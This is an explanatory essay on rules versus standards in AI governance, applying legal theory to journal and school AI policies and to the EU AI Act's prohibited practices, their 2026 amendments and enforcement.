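# Bright-line bans and case-by-case standards in governing the use of AI

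## What separates a rule from a standard

A bright-line ban and a case-by-case standard are two ways to limit the use of artificial intelligence (AI). A ban forbids specific uses in advance, such as AI-written text in a journal or any AI in an exam. A standard sets an aim, such as responsible use, and leaves an editor, teacher or judge to decide later whether a particular person met it. Journals, courts, schools and open source software projects began to face this choice once language models (AI systems that produce text on request) came into general use. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide which developers of large AI models should have safety duties.

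A journal whose editors worry about fluent but unreliable manuscripts could address this with either "no AI-generated text" or "authors answer for everything they submit" in its instructions to authors. Under the ban, an editor who receives a complaint has to find out whether a machine wrote the text. Under the responsibility clause, the editor has to decide whether the author did what a responsible author would have done, which nobody defined beforehand. An author who drafted with a language model and then checked every line breaks the ban but satisfies the responsibility clause, while an author who typed every word unaided and checked nothing complies with the ban but violates the clause.

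Lawyers would call "no AI-generated text" a rule and "authors answer for everything they submit" a standard. These terms are decades older than AI policies, and much of the careful thinking about them concerns speed limits, pilots' licences and railway crossings.

### When someone settles the content

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, drew the line by timing. A rule, or bright-line rule, is a command whose content the rule-maker fixes before anyone acts, so that applying it takes only a finding of fact. A standard is a command whose content someone settles afterwards, by judging the case. "Take reasonable care" is the usual example. (Technical standards, of the kind that engineers' committees publish, are something else.)

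Russell Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) illustrates the difference with two traffic laws. Under a limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver doing 66 has broken the law and one doing 65 has not, whatever the circumstances. Under a law against driving "faster than is reasonable", a court has to determine the driving conditions and then decide what speed was reasonable in them.

Under either form, somebody has to decide what the law covers. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. Lawmakers can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release, or they can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide, after a spill, whether this one was hazardous. He adds that if everyone knows the court will rely on a recent government study of the dangers, the vague law works almost exactly like the list. So whatever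 its wording, a law is more rule-like when people can know more about what it forbids before they act. By that test, "use AI responsibly" is more rule-like at a university whose disciplinary panel has published forty decisions than at one whose panel has published none.

Conversely, a command that looks fixed can leave a lot open. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), a primer for law students, compares three ways of keeping young people out of the American presidency. A minimum age of 35 is a hard rule. A requirement that the president be an "adult" is a softer rule. Twelve-year-olds clearly fail it and twenty-five-year-olds clearly pass, but someone has to draw a rather arbitrary line in between. A requirement that the president be "sufficiently mature" is a standard.

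"AI-generated text" is a less precise term than "35", and closer to "adult". It clearly covers a chapter that a model wrote from a one-line request, but the editors would have to decide whether it covers a paragraph that the author wrote in Portuguese and a model translated. In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976), Duncan Kennedy used the term "formal realizability" for the degree to which an official can apply a command just by checking easily distinguishable facts. He pointed out that lawyers disagree about which words are factual enough for this, and that their view shifts over time. In competition law, for instance, some writers thought "competition" could yield precise answers, while others thought it no better than a standard.

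### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and proxies

Kennedy's example is the age of majority. Suppose lawmakers want to protect people who are too immature to exercise free will, and set the age of legal capacity at 21. The rule is over-inclusive because it forbids conduct that would not cause the harm they wanted to prevent, such as a level-headed nineteen-year-old making a binding contract. It is also under-inclusive, since a hopelessly immature thirty-year-old can sign anything and suffer exactly that harm. Kennedy says that such a rule amounts to requiring officials to be arbitrary. Lawmakers who adopt it anyway have judged that letting officials decide case by case who has "free will" would produce worse arbitrariness and uncertainty.

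The mismatch arises because a birthday is a proxy, an easily measured feature that a rule uses in place of the thing that matters. AI policies use many proxies. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation uses computation as a proxy for danger. A journal's ban on AI-generated text uses the origin of a sentence as a proxy for its reliability. The ban is over-inclusive when it excludes a sound paper whose author used a model to improve the English, and under-inclusive when it allows a paper whose author made up the data without AI.

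A rule's scope affects how well it fits its purpose. As Kennedy notes, a single legal age for every purpose fits contracts worse than an age set only for contracts would. But when lawmakers set different ages for voting, drinking, driving, contracting and marrying, it becomes harder to tell which rule governs a borderline case. A journal with separate rules for AI copy-editing and AI drafting would soon have this problem, because an author who asks a model to "tighten" a paragraph and gets back a new one has arguably done both.

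### Complexity is a separate question

It is tempting to think of rules as crude and standards as subtle. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, an article of 1983, shows why that runs two things together. His example is the American regulation that grounded commercial pilots at 60. Diver supposes that the regulator wants a pilot to retire once the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement, and he offers three wordings:

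- No person may pilot a commercial aircraft after his sixtieth birthday.
- No person may do so who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- No person may do so who falls into one of the disqualifying categories in a set of tables, which combine experience, hours in the air, age, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and more.

The birthday and the tables are both rules because the regulator has decided everything before the pilot takes off, though the first is one line long and the second runs to pages. "Unreasonable risk" is also one line long, but it is a standard. Of the three wordings, it seems closest to what the regulator wants, though Diver warns that this depends on whether the people applying it understand "unreasonable" in the regulator's economic sense.

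Standards can be long, too. Korobkin describes a California case, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the court said it would not enforce a contract clause excusing a service provider's negligence if the clause violated public policy, and listed six characteristics relevant to that question. The test remained a standard because the court did not say how much weight each characteristic should get. A university that tells students to use AI "appropriately, considering the task, the course and the amount of assistance" has also set a standard, since it lists three factors without saying how to weigh them.

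A rule can have exceptions and still be a rule. A ban on AI that exempts spell-checking, translation and eighteen other named uses is one example, because an author can look up the answer before submitting. Exceptions that nobody could have foreseen make the ban less like a rule. In Korobkin's account, a speed limit remains a rule, if an impure one, when courts occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, drivers are in effect living under a standard.

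A standard usually becomes more like a rule through precedent. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court finds that a flat without heating is not habitable. Once later courts treat that finding as binding, the standard includes a rule that flats must have heating. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule.

He also doubts that standards are especially fine-grained in use, since that would require an adjudicator with almost unlimited time. Tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay, and nobody commissions a stack of expert studies for a negligence case over a modest sum. A teacher judging a hundred essays for "responsible use" of AI will probably look at only a couple of features in each.

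### Where the debate comes from

Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, trace the underlying problem to Aristotle, who saw that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and to Jeremy Bentham. In 1776, Bentham imagined a two-tier system in which the public would learn general standards and judges would make rules for individual cases when applying those standards.

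American law students usually learn the difference between a rule and a standard from two railway-crossing cases. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the first in 1927, after a train killed a driver named Goodman in daylight at a crossing he knew. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the court, held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle. The second case came seven years later and involved John Pokora, a truck driver hurt at a crossing in Springfield. Benjamin Cardozo, on the same court, refused to apply a fixed duty to get out and look, because whatever Pokora saw on foot might have been useless by the time he had climbed back in and driven forward. Cardozo thought courts should turn prudent conduct into a rule of law only where any reasonable person would call a failure to follow it negligent.

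The modern literature begins with *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), by the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner. According to Fon and Parisi, the paper proposed that legislators should choose how specific to make a law based on its total cost. Ehrlich and Posner predicted more rules where conduct is uniform, and they recognized that detailed rules go out of date faster when circumstances change.

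Two years later Kennedy denied that any neutral calculation could settle the choice between rules and standards. He argued that a preference for rigid rules tends to go with individualism, the outlook of a nineteenth-century contract law that expected people to look after themselves. A preference for standards such as good faith, he argued, goes with altruism. His claim was about private law, and it is not obvious that it applies to AI, since someone could want AI banned from a classroom without being an individualist.

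Diver broke "precision" into three parts. A command is transparent if its words have a well-defined and shared meaning, accessible if people can apply it without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. He sketched an experiment in which a random sample of the people concerned would apply the command to a set of hypothetical cases. How often they agree with one another measures transparency, how often they agree with the rule-maker measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. Diver thought these would be expensive proxies at best, but an editor could try the exercise on a draft AI policy in an afternoon.

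Pierre Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, reduced every legal directive to the formula "if this, then that", with a trigger and a response. Either half can be firm or loose. "If an author used AI without saying so, the editors will take appropriate action" has a fairly firm trigger and a very loose response. Schlag also retold the quarrel between Holmes and Cardozo as one in which each side always has an answer ready, so that it could go on for quite some time. (His Holmes is tidier than the real one, whose duty to get out already depended on whether the driver could "be sure otherwise".)

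Kaplow's 1992 article separated timing from complexity and then compared the costs of rules and standards. Frederick Schauer became the best-known defender of rules, and Cass Sunstein one of their critics. In *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020), Kevin Clermont complains that the distinction is itself vague, because scholars agree neither on what it measures nor on where the dividing line falls. He would define a rule as a checklist of yes-or-no conditions and a standard as a judgment on one or more scales. For most AI policies, his test and Kaplow's give the same answer, but Kaplow's is more practical because it depends only on whether the author could have known the outcome before submitting.

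### From a tool ban to a general duty

Between "no AI-generated text" and "authors answer for everything they submit" there is room for several other policies. A journal could adopt any of these:

| Form | Example | What the editor has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool ban | "Submissions may not contain AI-generated text." | Whether AI produced any of the text |
| Rebuttable presumption | "We reject AI-generated text unless the author proves that AI only translated it." | Whether AI produced the text, then whether the author has proved the exception |
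| Disclosure duty | "State which AI tools you used, and for what." | Whether the statement is there, and true |
| Verification duty | "One named author must certify having checked every reference." | Whether that author signed, and did the checking |
| Fault rule | "We reject any paper that cites a source that does not exist." | Whether the source exists |
| General duty of responsibility | "Authors answer for everything they submit." | Whether the author's conduct was good enough |

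A ban on AI tools applies regardless of the quality of the work. A rebuttable presumption has the same effect unless the person affected proves an exception, so whether it remains a rule depends on how the editors word that exception. "Unless AI only translated it" keeps the policy a rule, while "unless there is a good reason" introduces a standard through the exception.

Disclosure and verification duties leave authors free to use the tool. They resemble what Kennedy calls formalities, such as the requirement that certain contracts be in writing. Lawmakers impose formalities to make people notice what they are doing and to give a judge evidence of it later, but do not mind which choice people make. A signed certificate that someone checked the references serves both purposes. Kennedy adds that every formality imposes some burden, and that it is often unclear whether the lawmaker also meant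 the burden to deter. The same is true of disclosure duties. If authors expect editors to think less of a paper when they disclose using AI, the duty will work partly as a ban on using it, or partly as a reason not to disclose it.

The fault rule is as much a rule as the tool ban, because whether a cited source exists is a question of fact that the author could have answered before submitting. It is easy to mistake for a standard because it sits next to the general duty near the bottom of the table and, like that duty, applies regardless of which tool the author used. It differs from the tool ban in that it targets a checkable defect in the work. An institution must therefore decide both how much to settle in advance and whether to target the tool or the work, and an argument for settling things in advance does not by itself favour banning the tool.

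## The case for bright-line bans

Defenders of bans usually admit that a ban will sometimes produce the wrong result. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, defines a rule as an entrenched generalisation that people follow even when it fails to serve its purpose. If a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign to keep out nuisances, a waiter who treats the sign as a rule, rather than a rule of thumb, will turn away even a well-behaved guide dog.

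Courts sometimes apply a rule even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. Schauer's example is *United States v. Locke*, in which a statute required people to file a document before December 31 and the plaintiffs filed on December 31. Congress had obviously misdrafted the deadline, but the Supreme Court applied it literally. A journal editor who enforces a ban on AI by rejecting an excellent paper because a language model polished two paragraphs is doing much the same thing, and defenders of bans have to explain why the editor should.

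### Counting the mistakes

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) gives the best-known explanation. A rule can be worth following even where it gives a poor result, if people would make more mistakes judging the exceptions than following the rule. In an article from the same year, he asks whether it is immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten.

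Letting people correct a rule's mistakes can produce more mistakes, as an invented case with his numbers shows. A thousand students ask to use AI in an exam that bans it. The ban is wrong for six of them, who have a disability that the tool would offset. Examiners with the power to grant exceptions recognise four of the six. They also excuse eight of the other 994 students because of a persuasive story, though these eight have no good reason. With two old mistakes and eight new ones, the university makes ten mistakes instead of the six it would have made by giving examiners no discretion. This happens even though the examiners get most of the hard cases right and fewer than one in a hundred of the easy ones wrong.

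Suppose a ban gives the wrong answer in *w* cases out of *N*. Examiners with discretion correct a share *c* of those and wrongly excuse a share *f* of the rest. Discretion then produces fewer mistakes only if *c* × *w* is larger than *f* × (*N* − *w*). When a ban fits its purpose closely, *w* is small and even a tiny *f* is enough to make discretion worse. Discretion can do better if the ban fits badly. For example, if the ban is wrong for 200 students in a thousand, examiners who correct half of those cases and wrongly excuse 5% of the other 800 students make 140 mistakes, compared with 200 under the ban.

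Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, and Schauer says the comparison should multiply the frequency of each kind of mistake by the harm it does. In the exam example, if refusing a disabled student does ten times as much harm as wrongly excusing someone else, the ban's six mistakes do 60 units of harm and the examiners' ten do only 28, so the ban does more harm even though it makes fewer mistakes.

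So the claim holds when the rule fits well, when the people judging exceptions are prone to error, and when their errors are at least roughly as harmful as the rule's. Schauer says whether these conditions hold depends on the officials, the country and the period, and he has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials go wrong. But he rejects the assumption that officials who are free to depart from a rule will always do better than the rule.

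There is reason to expect people who decide case by case to err toward leniency. DeCew (1994), in *Playing By the Rules*, a review of Schauer's book, lists bias, ignorance, incompetence and confusion as the sources of error Schauer has in mind. Sherwin, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, describes Schauer's use of research on how judges think. A judge resolving a concrete dispute is prone to the availability heuristic, giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. A student asking for an exception is in the room, while the people a lenient practice would harm are not. Lobbying makes this worse, since a company will often spend more to get an exemption than anyone will spend to oppose it.

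Schauer's second argument is about who should decide, and it does not depend on how often officials make mistakes. The American constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might conclude that thirty-five is now a better measure of maturity, and might be right, but most people would still say that revising the constitution is not its job. Schauer is similarly reluctant to let a police officer plant a listening device without a court order in a case outside the listed exceptions, even if the surveillance would be for the best, because the officer would be rewriting the list. The same argument can be used to argue that a parliament should decide whether the police may scan faces in a crowd, even if police officers are good at judging when to do it.

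The main difficulty is that people subject to a rule still decide for themselves whether to follow it. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* gives the example of drivers, who know that a traffic rule only approximates how to travel safely. A rational driver will therefore judge independently what is safe, which brings back the errors the rule was supposed to prevent. An author who is sure that a model improved a paper without harming it will reason the same way about a journal's ban on using models.

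Schauer replies with what he calls the asymmetry of authority. It may be rational for the author to break the ban and also rational for the journal to stop them, because it expects many authors to misjudge when breaking it is justified. The journal could punish every breach, including those that turned out well. Schauer thinks this would be effective but hard to keep up, because people dislike punishing good decisions. Alternatively, the journal could severely punish only the breaches that turned out badly, so that authors break the ban only when they are very sure. This would keep the ban, but editors would again have to judge results. Schauer also mentions training people to value following rules, which is slower but does not require anyone to reject good papers.

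### Notice and cheap decisions

A more familiar argument is that people can know what a ban forbids before they act. A company deciding whether to build an emotion-recognition product can plan around "no emotion recognition at work" more easily than around "no unfair monitoring". This assumes that people agree on what the words mean and hear about the ban in time. Finland raised the second point in 2026 in comments to the Council of the EU on proposed changes to the EU's AI law. It objected that adding prohibitions could delay the changes and reduce predictability, and that companies needed enough notice before the law applied to them.

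Schauer thinks people overstate the value of certainty. As DeCew reports, he also doubts that certainty alone justifies strict rules, because people can get much of it from rules that officials take seriously but may revise.

One argument for a ban is that it lets an institution think a question through once instead of in every case. *Second-Order Decisions* uses the term "High-Low" for decisions that take a lot of thought in advance and very little afterwards, such as settling on a way to manage a health problem. This approach is worthwhile when there will be many similar cases and the people handling them are short of time, which is why some open source maintainers ban AI-written contributions. Schauer similarly argues that in ordinary life nobody has the mental capacity to consider everything relevant to every decision. He concedes that a ban's efficiency comes with a greater likelihood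 of wrong results.

### Erosion by exceptions

Suppose a teacher bans AI from essays and then lets one student use it to check grammar. The next student wants help with sentence structure, and the one after that wants help with the order of the paragraphs. Each request is close to one the teacher has already granted, so refusing it looks arbitrary. By the end of term, students are using AI in ways the teacher would have rejected in September. A teacher who expects this has a reason to refuse the grammar request, even if they believe it is harmless.

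Schauer gives a starker example in a footnote. Someone who believes that torture is wrong except when the victim is a torturer might still support a ban on all torture, because officials with permission to torture torturers would end up torturing other people. The ban is deliberately over-inclusive, since it also forbids torture that its supporter doesn't consider wrong.

The argument works only if granting one exception makes later ones more likely and those later exceptions are bad, which is not always true. A school that exempts dictation software for students who cannot type may find that the exception does not spread, because students need a doctor's letter to qualify. A ban that allows exceptions only where there is a clear place to stop is therefore easier to defend than a ban with no exceptions.

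Rigidity can also lead people to abandon a rule altogether. Schauer says judges may need the power to revise rules when the results would otherwise be too unjust or silly for a society to tolerate. In his account of American law, rules have presumptive force. A judge looks quickly for anything outrageous and follows the rule unless there is a reason of great strength to depart from it. A teacher could treat an AI ban the same way, though the risk of a slippery slope would then depend on how strictly the teacher applied the "great strength" standard.

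### Holding back together

Two companies that sell image generators might both prefer a market in which nobody sells fake nude pictures of real people, but each might expect to lose customers if it alone refused to make them. A shared ban lets both stop at once. A duty to "act responsibly" is less useful because each company can persuade itself that its own filters are responsible, and neither can easily tell whether the other is cheating.

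This works if the companies prefer joint restraint, if they or a regulator can detect a breach, and if the ban covers every serious competitor. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. Campaigners for international red lines want states to solve this by agreeing on the same limits.

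### Uses that are wrong whatever their results

Most of these arguments would support a fault rule as well as a tool ban. But the claim that some uses of AI are wrong in themselves supports banning those uses. If every instance of a practice is wrong, a ban on it prohibits nothing harmless, so the usual objection that bans are over-inclusive does not apply.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, has published one of the longest lists of such bans. The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* would prohibit:

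- systems that detect emotions
- social scoring, meaning ranking people by their behaviour or predicted characteristics
- using surveillance data to set prices or wages
- using AI to deny health insurance claims
- selling data from the monitoring of workers to outside vendors
- replacing public school teachers with AI
- sexually explicit deepfakes and deepfakes about elections
- using AI to groom or sexually exploit minors
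- predictive policing
- military applications
- using AI to help extract oil, gas and coal

AI Now gives one reason for the whole list: clear prohibitions signal that the public decides whether, where and how AI gets used. This is close to Schauer's argument about who should decide. It is less obviously an argument that each use is wrong whatever its results. Grooming a child is plainly wrong regardless of results, but the objection to AI in oil extraction presumably depends on its effects on the climate. The insurance item would let an insurer use a model to approve claims but not to refuse them. That makes sense if it is wrong for a machine to turn a sick person down, and also if AI Now expects insurers to misuse the tool.

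The items also vary in how much judgment they require. An official can check whether a company sold monitoring data, but has to judge whether a school has "replaced" a teacher when one adult supervises sixty children working with a chatbot.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU has put several of these ideas into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe it as built on the European system of product safety, with bans for some practices and risk management for others. The bans, in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

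The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They followed an international outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Users had been able to make thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), and the bans applied from 2 December.

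The same deregulatory package offers a small test of the argument about erosion, because it weakened looser duties but left the bans intact. Legislators gave companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems but, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out, did not suspend or defer the existing prohibitions. They also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a "sufficient level" of it, and now have to take measures to support its development.

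This is only one episode, and part of it has another explanation. The EU said it changed the timetable partly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need for the high-risk duties. This also supports the case for bans, which could start early because they needed less preparation. EDRi, however, argues that legislators added the new prohibition through the wrong process, since the Act already had a procedure for reviewing the list, and that reopening the Act has emboldened industry lobbying.

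### How much of Article 5 is a rule

An article in The National Law Review calls the AI Act's prohibitions "solid walls" that apply regardless of safeguards or oversight, but the Act's text is more mixed. The table draws on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Prohibited practice | What someone still has to judge |
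| --- | --- |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Whether it "materially" distorts behaviour and risks "significant harm" |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same |
| Making sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | For general-purpose tools, whether safeguards were "reasonable and adequate" |
| Social scoring | Whether the resulting treatment is out of context, "unjustified or disproportionate" |
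| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Whether the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by scraping images | Whether the scraping was "untargeted" |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Whether the purpose is medical or safety |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Fairly little, since the text lists the traits |
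| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Whether it is "strictly necessary" for a listed purpose |

The ban on inferring listed traits from biometric data is close to a pure rule, because an inspector mostly has to find out what the system does. The ban on manipulation, though framed as a prohibition, is a standard. It might or might not cover a shopping app that nudges people into buying things they later regret, depending on how much the app distorted their choices and how much it harmed them.

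The Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They give examples on both sides of each line, which helps companies with easy cases. For "significant harm", they list factors to weigh, such as severity and reversibility, but set no threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts. If regulators follow the examples consistently, the article will become more like a rule in Kaplow's sense, but the harm test remains a standard, like the California court's list of unweighted factors.

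The police provision bans live face recognition but sets out a procedure for exceptions. Officers may use the technology to search for missing persons and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these uses. Officers then need prior authorisation from a court or independent authority, which must find the use necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

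This resembles a rebuttable presumption, because the police must show that the exception applies. Some parts are precise, such as the 24-hour limit and the requirement that a suspect's offence carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. But judges will have to decide what the most important term, "strictly necessary", means one request at a time. Giving that decision to a judge should at least ease Schauer's worry about police officers revising their own rules. How often judges refuse would help show whether the ban is eroding, and the Act requires annual reports on the number of requests and their results.

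The new ban on sexual images also combines a bright line with a standard. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". It is an outright ban for apps whose purpose is to undress people without their consent. But a general image generator falls under the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users break the law only when they use a system in order to make such images. Grok, the subject of the scandal behind the amendment, is a general tool, so the standard applies to it.

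Legislators did not ban the capability itself because many image models can produce a nude picture, and such a ban would have removed products that people use for other things. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the capability. They suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training models to refuse and filtering outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Kaminski and Selbst note that EU courts read a law in light of its declared purpose, so the recitals matter in interpreting the ban. But "state of the art" will mean something different in 2028, and providers cannot know today what it will require then.

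### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's prohibitions applied for eighteen months before the rules on enforcing them took effect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office handles systems from companies that also supply the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems.

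EU member states had to appoint those authorities by August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban on nude images. Belgium had a draft law but no date for a vote on it.

Denmark is further along. Its digital agency reported in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). On the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their app stores, search results and social networks.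 Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also lists formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images that the Commission and Irish and British regulators opened before the new prohibition applied.

The gaps matter more because the AI Act gives individuals no right of redress, as Kaminski and Selbst point out. National courts may still let people rely on some of its provisions. A woman in Belgium who finds a fake nude picture of herself may have a claim under other laws, but under Article 5 she mostly has to wait for an authority to act, and Belgium has not yet appointed one.

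## The case for judging each use

People have to write a rule before they see the cases it will govern, and most of the objections in Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) follow from this. Sunstein still sees a place for rules, and credits them with letting people who disagree about much else agree on what the law is. A divided editorial board, for example, may well find it easier to agree on "no AI-generated text" than on why such text is bad. But he thinks the rule of law also requires attention to particular cases, and that officials can legitimately make some of the law when they apply it.

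### Where rules misfire

Suppose a journal banned AI-generated text in 2023 because its editors were worried about essays from chatbots. The ban would also cover a linguist who quotes chatbot output to analyse it, and an author with paralysed hands who dictates fragments and lets software turn them into sentences. The editors weren't thinking of either case. They can add exceptions once such cases come up, but the next product will bring more that they didn't foresee.

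The right answer about the same conduct can change over time. Korobkin gives the example of a manufacturer that leaves out a safety device, which may be reasonable while the device is expensive but unreasonable a year later, when the price has fallen. A law requiring "cost-justified" precautions works in both years, but lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule about that specific device. AI changes fast enough to make outdated rules a serious problem. Rangone and Megale, in *Risks Without Rights*, warn that the risk categories the AI Act sets in advance might become obsolete, and they say the spread of large language models has already shown this.

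A clear line also lets people work out how close to it they can go. In Korobkin's hypothetical, the limit at night is 100 decibels, and a selfish neighbour plays his stereo at 99, by an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep. Considerate neighbours may do the same because they take the limit as a sign of what the community accepts. Similarly, an author facing a ban on AI-generated text can have a model plan every paragraph and then type the paragraphs by hand. A court applying an "unreasonable noise" standard could consider the open window, and an editor applying a duty of responsibility could ask whether the author understood the plan.

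Sunstein also argues that rules can hide discretion by moving it elsewhere. If a statute fixes the sentence for an offence, the judge has no choice, but the prosecutor still decides whether to charge anyone. A university that bans all AI, including grammar checkers, gives its teachers a similar power. Nearly every student has broken the ban, so a teacher can report the ones she dislikes without being asked to explain why she let the others go. A panel applying a standard would at least have to give reasons to the students it judged.

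This is a good argument against bans that almost everyone breaks. It is weaker against narrow bans, since prosecutors and teachers also choose whom to pursue under standards. Korobkin adds that an official with a personal agenda can misapply either a rule or a standard, but that mistakes with rules tend to be more obvious and so easier to correct on appeal.

### Reasoning from case to case

Sunstein defends a form of casuistry, which means deciding a case by comparing it with other cases instead of deducing the answer from a general rule. Suppose an editor has accepted a paper whose author drafted it in Portuguese, had a model translate it and checked the translation. The editor has rejected another paper because its author had a model write the literature review from a list of titles. She would compare these two cases with that of a new author who read forty papers, took notes and had a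 model turn the notes into a review.

The model wrote both the rejected review and the new one, but this time the author had read the literature. The editor decides that the problem with the rejected review was that nobody had read the papers, and she accepts the new one. She begins to form a principle that authors must be able to vouch for what their text says. She might not have thought of it before comparing the two reviews, and colleagues who disagree with her about AI in general may still accept her decision.

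Sunstein has other ways to avoid choosing between rigid rules and no rules. He would let officials and citizens soften a rule in some cases. He also favours "privately adaptable" rules, which allocate entitlements without specifying outcomes. For instance, a publisher could give every illustrator the right to refuse AI-made variations of her drawings, and let her sell permission if she wants to. The amount of AI in the finished book would then depend on what the illustrators and the publisher agree to.

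Schauer's worry that a vivid case can distort a judge's decision also applies to making law. The common law and the constitutional requirement of a "case or controversy" both reflect a strong American preference for developing law through real disputes. Schauer argues that an unrepresentative dispute may lead the lawmaker to make worse law. A journal whose first AI case involves a fraudster who invented patients will probably adopt a harsher practice than one whose first case is the Portuguese translation.

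Sunstein later qualified the case for narrow decisions. In *Problems with Minimalism* (2006), he writes that a preference for them imposes severe burdens on other decision-makers and may well create more errors. Even if the editor's three decisions are all right, her colleagues at the journal have to guess what she would do with a fourth paper. Sunstein concludes that a general preference for narrow decisions is no more defensible than a general preference for rules.

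### What counts as using AI

In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, Castro (2023) compares AI to a knife, which chefs, soldiers and surgeons use for different purposes. Regulators write separate safety requirements for scalpels, kitchen knives and the blades on power tools. Similarly, the same language model can write a scam email for a criminal and a practice one for a bank training its staff. A ban on the model would stop both. The knife example supports narrower laws more than vaguer ones, though, since the requirements for scalpels can be completely fixed.

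Companies have also built AI into tools that many people don't think of as AI. Search engines show generated summaries above the links, word processors and phone keyboards suggest the rest of a sentence, and translation software has run on neural networks for years. An author who took a ban on "any use of AI" literally would have to avoid much of the software on an ordinary laptop. Most authors will assume the ban covers less, but they may disagree with the editors, or with one another, about how much less.

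Legislators have had the same difficulty. Castro says an early version of the AI Act defined AI so broadly that it would probably have covered Microsoft Excel. Ebers (2024) says in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the final definition still covers almost all software. It refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may" adapt after deployment, so it sets no minimum level of autonomy and does not require a system to adapt. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but Ebers thinks this exclusion leaves out very little software.

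AI is hard to define partly because the meaning of the term has changed. Herbosch notes in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that early definitions emphasised simulating human intelligence, while recent ones emphasise autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. Opponents of regulation need a definition as well. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium was itself a bright-line ban, aimed at states instead of companies, and courts would have had to decide which laws it blocked. Herbosch argues that both the moratorium and the AI Act risk covering too much or too little.

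A ban can avoid much of this problem by naming a practice, as the AI Act does with inferring emotions at work, because an inspector then rarely needs to know exactly what counts as AI. A standard does not necessarily help, because an editor who enforces "use AI responsibly" still has to decide whether the author used AI. Only a duty that applies regardless of the tool, such as taking responsibility for everything one submits, avoids the question altogether.

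### The same test for people and machines

Castro thinks regulation in general should ignore which tool is used. His first principle, "Avoid pro-human biases", is that anything legal for a person should generally be legal for an AI system, and anything illegal for a person should be illegal for the system too. If a security guard may verify the identity of people entering a building, a company should be free to use AI for that. If selling a piece of music infringes copyright, it should not matter whether a person or a machine produced it.

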